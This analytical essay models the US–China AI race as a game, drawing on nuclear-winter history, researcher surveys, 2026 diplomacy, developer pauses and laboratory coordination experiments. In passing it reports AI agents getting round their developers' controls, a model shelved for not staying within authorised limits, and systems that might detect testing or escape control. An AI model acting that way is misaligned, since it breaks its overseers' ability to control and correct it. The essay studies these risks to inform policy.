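Before the theory of nuclear winter, a government that could disarm its rival might have seen attacking alone as the best outcome. Attacking loses that appeal once the chance of ruining the climate passes 10%, so a leader can decide against it without being convinced by the science.

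The victim's payoff of −1 is far too mild, since thousands of warheads would do it enormous damage directly. If being attacked without replying were worse than −9, the victim would want to fire back, and the harmony game would become a stag hunt. The attacker's comparison between T and R would stay the same.

Sagan saw that weapons designers might get around the problem with small warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding. These start few fires, so several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. He thought such weapons would be provocative because they would be ideal for a first strike. In the table, they would move the attacker back to the top row.

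Robock and Toon (2012) concluded in *Self-assured destruction* that a war between the United States and Russia could still produce a nuclear winter after the New START reductions, so an attack by either could be suicidal. They also considered a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Those 100 bombs hold about 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. The smoke could make the world colder than it was in the Little Ice Age, and crop production in parts of the United States and China would fall by about 20% for four years.

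Countries that took no part in a nuclear war would suffer too. Sagan warned that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia could collapse without a bomb falling on them. This danger gave every government a reason to press the nuclear powers to disarm. States that don't build advanced AI could object to those that do on the same grounds.

### How much soot would rise

*Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) reports a newer estimate, from the University of Exeter, of the effects of a nuclear war near the border between Ukraine and Russia. In this scenario, five million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere. The northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C on average in the first year, and parts of Russia cool by as much as 5°C. The disruption lasts about six years. A Russian government that started such a war would damage its own harvests.

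However, the five million tonnes were an assumption of the simulation, which other studies of limited nuclear war also use. The main scientific objection is to this assumption. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether that much would reach that height.

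Many factors could limit how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, lists gaps in knowledge about how much fuel modern cities contain, whether rubble burns as well as standing buildings, and how much soot rain removes on the way up. Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today. The committee did no modelling of its own but suggested that researchers test wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single detonation.

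Uncertainty builds up along the steps from explosion to famine, much as it does from a misaligned AI to a catastrophe. The National Academies committee found it greatest for fires and their smoke, and for the effects on ecosystems and society. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), Stanford University's announcement of a lecture by Toon, notes that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on the planet. Deaths from blast and burns are fairly easy to calculate, unlike those from climate change and the breakdown of society.

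Scientists also divide by institution on this question. According to Ross, those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. In the 1980s, Sagan's chief opponent was Teller, who had first asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Teller said there was too much uncertainty to know whether the climate would cool, though he didn't deny that it might.

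Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, and adds that neither side was politically neutral. That is a reason to look closely at their work, but it isn't evidence of how much soot would rise. Uncertainty alone doesn't support an attack either, because someone who relied on Teller's point would still have to show that the chance of disaster was small enough to accept.

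### Whether governments changed course

The evidence that research on nuclear winter changed policy is mixed. The world's nuclear arsenals fell from a peak of about 65,000 weapons in 1986 to fewer than 20,000 by the early 2010s, and some climate scientists partly credit the research. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said years later that the models had spurred him to act, but a politician's memory of his own motives is weak evidence. The Cold War also ended in the same period, which gave the US and Soviet governments other reasons to disarm.

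Later behaviour points the other way. Robock and Toon complained in 2012 that military planners treated the climate effects as collateral damage. Ross reports that the US Defense Department's assessments had covered only immediate effects such as blast and local fallout. Ross also reports that essentially all the nuclear states are now modernising or expanding their arsenals. Fears about the climate partly motivated the treaty banning nuclear weapons that the UN General Assembly passed in 2017, but its supporters are states without the weapons. A UN panel is due to publish a new study in 2027.

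No state has launched a nuclear attack since 1945, but this can't show how much the nuclear winter argument added to deterrence. One would expect the same if leaders feared only retaliation or had no wish to attack.

### Why AI has no LA-602

The ignition question was unusually easy to settle in advance, because the physicists needed to compare only two rates and understood the forces involved. Even with the worst plausible value for each unknown, they found that the reaction would die out. Their result held at any temperature, so it also covered hydrogen bombs, which nobody had built yet.

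A similar calculation for AI would need an upper limit on the chance that a project produces a misaligned system, or on what such a system could do after escaping. No theory provides either limit. Assuming the worst plausible value for each unknown makes catastrophe nearly certain, as it does for Yudkowsky and Soares, so this method can't reassure anyone. Optimistic values can make the danger almost vanish. Even a careful personal estimate such as Carlsmith's can double in about a year, which would be unusual for an estimate of a physical quantity.

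The Trinity test showed that similar bombs would not ignite the air. Tests of an AI system can't provide the same assurance about a more capable successor, which may have different aims or recognise that it is being tested.

Even a good physics calculation can leave something out. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. If a calculation puts a risk at three in a million but has a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, the chance of error matters more than the calculated risk. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea, and wrote that the case for running even a slight risk looked weak to an outsider.

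A second party also affects the two dangers differently. Two bombs of the same type are subject to the same laws of nature, but two AI projects may use different methods and fail for different reasons. The ignition case is therefore a good example of c1 equaling c2, but not good evidence that they are equal for AI.

Nuclear winter is closer to the AI problem. Scientists can't test it by experiment and have to estimate a long chain of steps, and some of the experts work for institutions with a stake in the answer. AI developers likewise judge the safety of systems they hope to sell. The choices are less alike, because nuclear winter would follow from an attack that went as planned, whereas losing control of an AI would mean the project had gone wrong. A racer can therefore accept that the danger is real and still believe its own project will be careful enough to avoid it.

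A state also gives up more by holding back in the AI race. A nuclear power that doesn't attack keeps what it has, provided that its rival doesn't attack either, whereas a state that gives up advanced AI may lose commercial and scientific benefits even if nobody else races. Sagan's threshold also has no AI equivalent. He could recommend cutting arsenals below a certain number of warheads, which inspectors could in principle count, but nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before losing control of it endangered everyone.

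## How experts, governments and test subjects respond to the risk from one racer

No government knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so each acts on its own estimate. Two states whose true payoffs form a stag hunt will still race if their leaders think that racing alone carries almost no risk of catastrophe. The outcome therefore depends partly on beliefs about c1, the risk when one side races, and c2, the risk when both do. Evidence on these beliefs is patchy, and few researchers have asked about the two risks separately.

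### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The group wrote to about 20,000 researchers in October 2023, and 15% of those it reached took part. It looked for signs that the participants held unusual opinions and found none that would change the results much.

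Participants estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question.

| Cause named in the question | Participants | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

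Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of participants put the chance at 10% or more. A separate question assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. In response, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes.

The question about losing control drew the highest median, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them combined. Respondents saw randomly assigned versions of the question, so the wording probably caused the difference. Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The survey is therefore a poor measure of the risk, but good evidence that worry about it is common among AI researchers.

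Participants also estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. The argument that one project could ruin everyone relies heavily on AI systems seeking power, so some researchers who expect a disaster may be thinking of a different kind.

None of these questions concerns who is racing. In the closest one, participants chose the rate of global AI progress that would make them most optimistic. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. But Grace and colleagues told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which leaves out the choice a state faces, whether to slow down when its rival may not.

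No known survey has asked for separate estimates of the risk with one racer and with two, so nobody has measured c1 or c2. They can't be calculated from the existing answers either. If a researcher answers 12%, and thinks there is an 80% chance that both states will race and a 20% chance that only one will, the 12% is a weighted average of c2 and c1, and many pairs of values produce it. In the table, catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing the race (d = 9).

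| c1 | c2 | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.35 | Chicken |
| 4% | 14% | 0.60 | 0 | −1.32 | −1.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | 12% | −0.20 | 0 | −1.96 | −1.08 | Stag hunt |

A government that knew only the 12% figure couldn't tell whether a threat or an assurance would make its rival hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* has the same problem. Its 15% chance of catastrophe when a racing state wins comes from surveys that didn't specify how many states were racing.

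### Later estimates

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several much higher estimates from current and former researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

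Williams's figure is for a world in which everyone keeps going, so it is closer to c2 than any survey result is. If c2 were 70% and d were 9, a state would do better to yield to a racer than to join it unless c1 was above about 66%. Below that threshold, the game would be chicken if c1 was under 10% and harmony if it was higher. But Klainerman gives no matching estimate for a single racer, and people who announce a probability of extinction are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

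An audience at Harvard also gave high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who had answered a nearly identical question. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the organisers had added a remark about AI advancing "unimpeded", which also moves the question toward c2. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. That might explain some low estimates, though people who study AI safety may do so because they were already worried.

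### Public opinion

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that people increasingly fear a loss of control and that this would make a pause easier to sustain. It cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. It also cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and two of the preprint's seven researchers work there, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll gave similar results.

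The trend is less clear among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues found that the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while answers to the extinction questions hardly changed. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

In all four games, a state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so support for a ban doesn't show which game the public thinks its country is playing. Pollsters would learn more by asking Americans whether they would still want to stop if China carried on, and whether they would want to race if China stopped.

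### What Trump and Xi have said

Official statements in the United States stress winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim in September 2026 that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, "almost completely good". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he added that it had some bad elements needing careful management. He also said the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation".

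China's president, Xi Jinping, talks more about shared danger. He told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July he had told a conference in Shanghai that AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. That proposal is in tension with the worry about control, because a model that anyone can download is hard to withdraw.

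If Trump means what he says, he either thinks c1 is low or values winning very highly, and either way racing alone looks attractive. But public speeches are weak evidence of belief. A leader who thinks the game is chicken has a reason to sound committed to racing, while one whose country is behind has a reason to call for restraint whatever he thinks of the risk, because a slower race would let his country catch up.

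### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that the United States and China are both racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he argued that there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first. Chinese policy has put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. He warned that American talk of a race could start one, since a government whose rival promises to dominate it has a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues similarly judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

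The strongest evidence that China is also racing comes from its companies. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to work toward superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this announcement to argue against a pause by the United States alone. A company's plan isn't a national programme, but the Chinese government has more control over its companies than the American government has over its own. A secret programme would also leave few public signs, and China may be holding back partly because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips. If so, we can infer little from its restraint about what it would do with enough chips.

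If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the world is already close to having only one racing state, and the danger it faces now is c1, the risk from one racer. The United States would then have to justify racing against a rival that holds back. With d at 9, racing makes sense only if c1 is below 10%, unless the United States expects China to start racing soon. This risk also includes any that comes from carelessness as American companies race one another.

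### The dialogue between the United States and China

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the shared danger. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements each published after their leaders met in Washington in September. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called it AI.

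On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

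Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards were a good idea. Asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. So at the end of November, the dialogue consisted of an incident channel, a plan to compare tests and an unwritten understanding about weapons. The leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

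The incident channel concerns a danger that one side can create alone. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could show that an intrusion by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The Medicare breach raised this problem between friendly countries. By agreeing to a channel, both governments accept that one country's AI could harm the other by accident. But the investor Stephen Wu pointed out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

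None of this limits how fast either side develops AI. Sharing tests could even make racing more attractive, the effect that *Safety Not Guaranteed* warned of. Suppose better testing lowers the risk from 12% to 8%, whether one state races or both do. If both would race anyway, each is better off, with −0.72 instead of −1.08. But the value of racing alone rises from −0.20 to 0.20, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

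Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump felt free to talk because Trump was confident that the United States was ahead. That resembles the model in which a leader has room to be cautious, but Trump has talked without slowing down.

### Developers that paused

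Some companies have stopped parts of their work without waiting for a treaty. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader halt to training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after another agent got round its controls. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

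Competitors kept releasing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Google announced its new leading model on 30 September. Companies train models well before releasing them, so these dates don't prove that anyone sped up to exploit the pauses.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped partly because of what their own systems had done, without any promise that their rivals would do the same. This resembles the behaviour of a player in harmony, and it suggests that a developer will give up some speed when it sees its own project as dangerous. It does not suggest that a developer would let a rival win, because a pause of a few weeks sacrifices much less than leaving the race, and both companies had other reasons to act, including angry governments and customers who might lose confidence in them.

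In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, which it could do alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Neither company offered to slow down even if others did not, so their position on pace resembles a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it could count on the rest to do the same.

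Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report, published two days after Amodei's essay, in which Trump said that a smart president was enough to rein in AI. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had helped propose deterring rivals by sabotage, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a far more capable superintelligence. VOA reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to ban superintelligence.

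### Simulated races

Researchers have also watched people play out a whole AI race in a game called *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players.

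In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. It can do either in secret. The teams commit before they see each other's choices, and a facilitator then works out the results. Research leads up to radically transformative AI, which changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can also win through military, cyber or diplomatic power. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

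Several teams often finish in the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. The rules therefore assume the point in dispute, that one project can ruin things for everyone, and they treat each project's chance of failure as independent. The results show how people behave when they know the rules make c1 high, but not whether it is high in reality.

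Players in the games mostly raced anyway. In almost all the games, facilitators offered a deploying team the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Companies told governments how much safety mattered and then neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were fragile. When facilitators secretly asked each party whether it would comply, at least one usually broke the agreement.

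The games went better when players started early and built trust over years, with strict verification. After running the games, the three facilitators had also become more willing to accept China "winning", as long as an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Such a guarantee would make restraint easier in the AI model. When the risk is 20% and d is 9, the confidence a state needs in its rival falls from 44% to 29% if losing becomes no worse than mutual restraint.

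The players were not representative of governments. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Even these players raced, so less worried officials might do worse. But players face no consequences after the session if they deploy a dangerous system, and they may simply want to see how the story turns out. Officials also have more than a few hours to negotiate.

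Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators also designed the game and reported on it, so their expectations could have shaped the stories. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The findings are a useful list of ways a race might go wrong, but they don't show how often each would happen.

### Students in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments use simpler games and real money. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil put students in groups of 14 to 16. Each student privately chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times his or her own number.

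Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Matching the lowest number was always best, so the game is a stag hunt with the weakest-link rule.

In the first round, 31% of the 107 students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1. The students could see the lowest number after each round, and those who had chosen higher numbers lowered their choices to limit their losses. Nobody gained by starting the decline, and everyone ended up with about half of what they could have earned together.

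Pairs did much better. When the same two students played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there. Group size helps to explain the difference. A student choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if there is more than a 50% chance that everybody else will. A single partner only has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, but if there are 14 others who decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to.

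For AI, the result suggests that the number of projects matters as well as the number of states. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might resemble the pairs if each government controls its own companies. If a dozen developers could each cause a catastrophe and decided independently, the large groups would be the better comparison. But the students could win no prize by choosing a low number, so the experiment leaves out the temptation to race alone.

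The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each student in a group of six €40 in an experiment reported in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Over ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common fund. If the group collected €120, the students kept whatever they had left, which tempted each of them to pay in less. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start.

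| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected amount left if nobody pays | Amount left if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The students were more willing to give something up when the danger was greater, which is the direction the temptation test predicts. But half the groups failed even when paying a fair share left each member with five times as much, on average, as paying nothing. A student who paid nothing could hope that the other five would cover the shortfall by paying €24 each, but cautious states couldn't make up for a reckless AI project in this way.

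Both experiments differ greatly from a decision about superintelligence. The students risked small sums of money, while a government might risk its whole population, which could make it more careful. Unlike the students, governments can also negotiate, inspect and punish. But Milinski's students knew the exact size of the danger and could see what the group had paid after every round, and Van Huyck's students could learn from a bad round and play another. The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions, such as pairs with large groups or a 90% risk with a 50% risk, than for predicting how often two governments would hold back.
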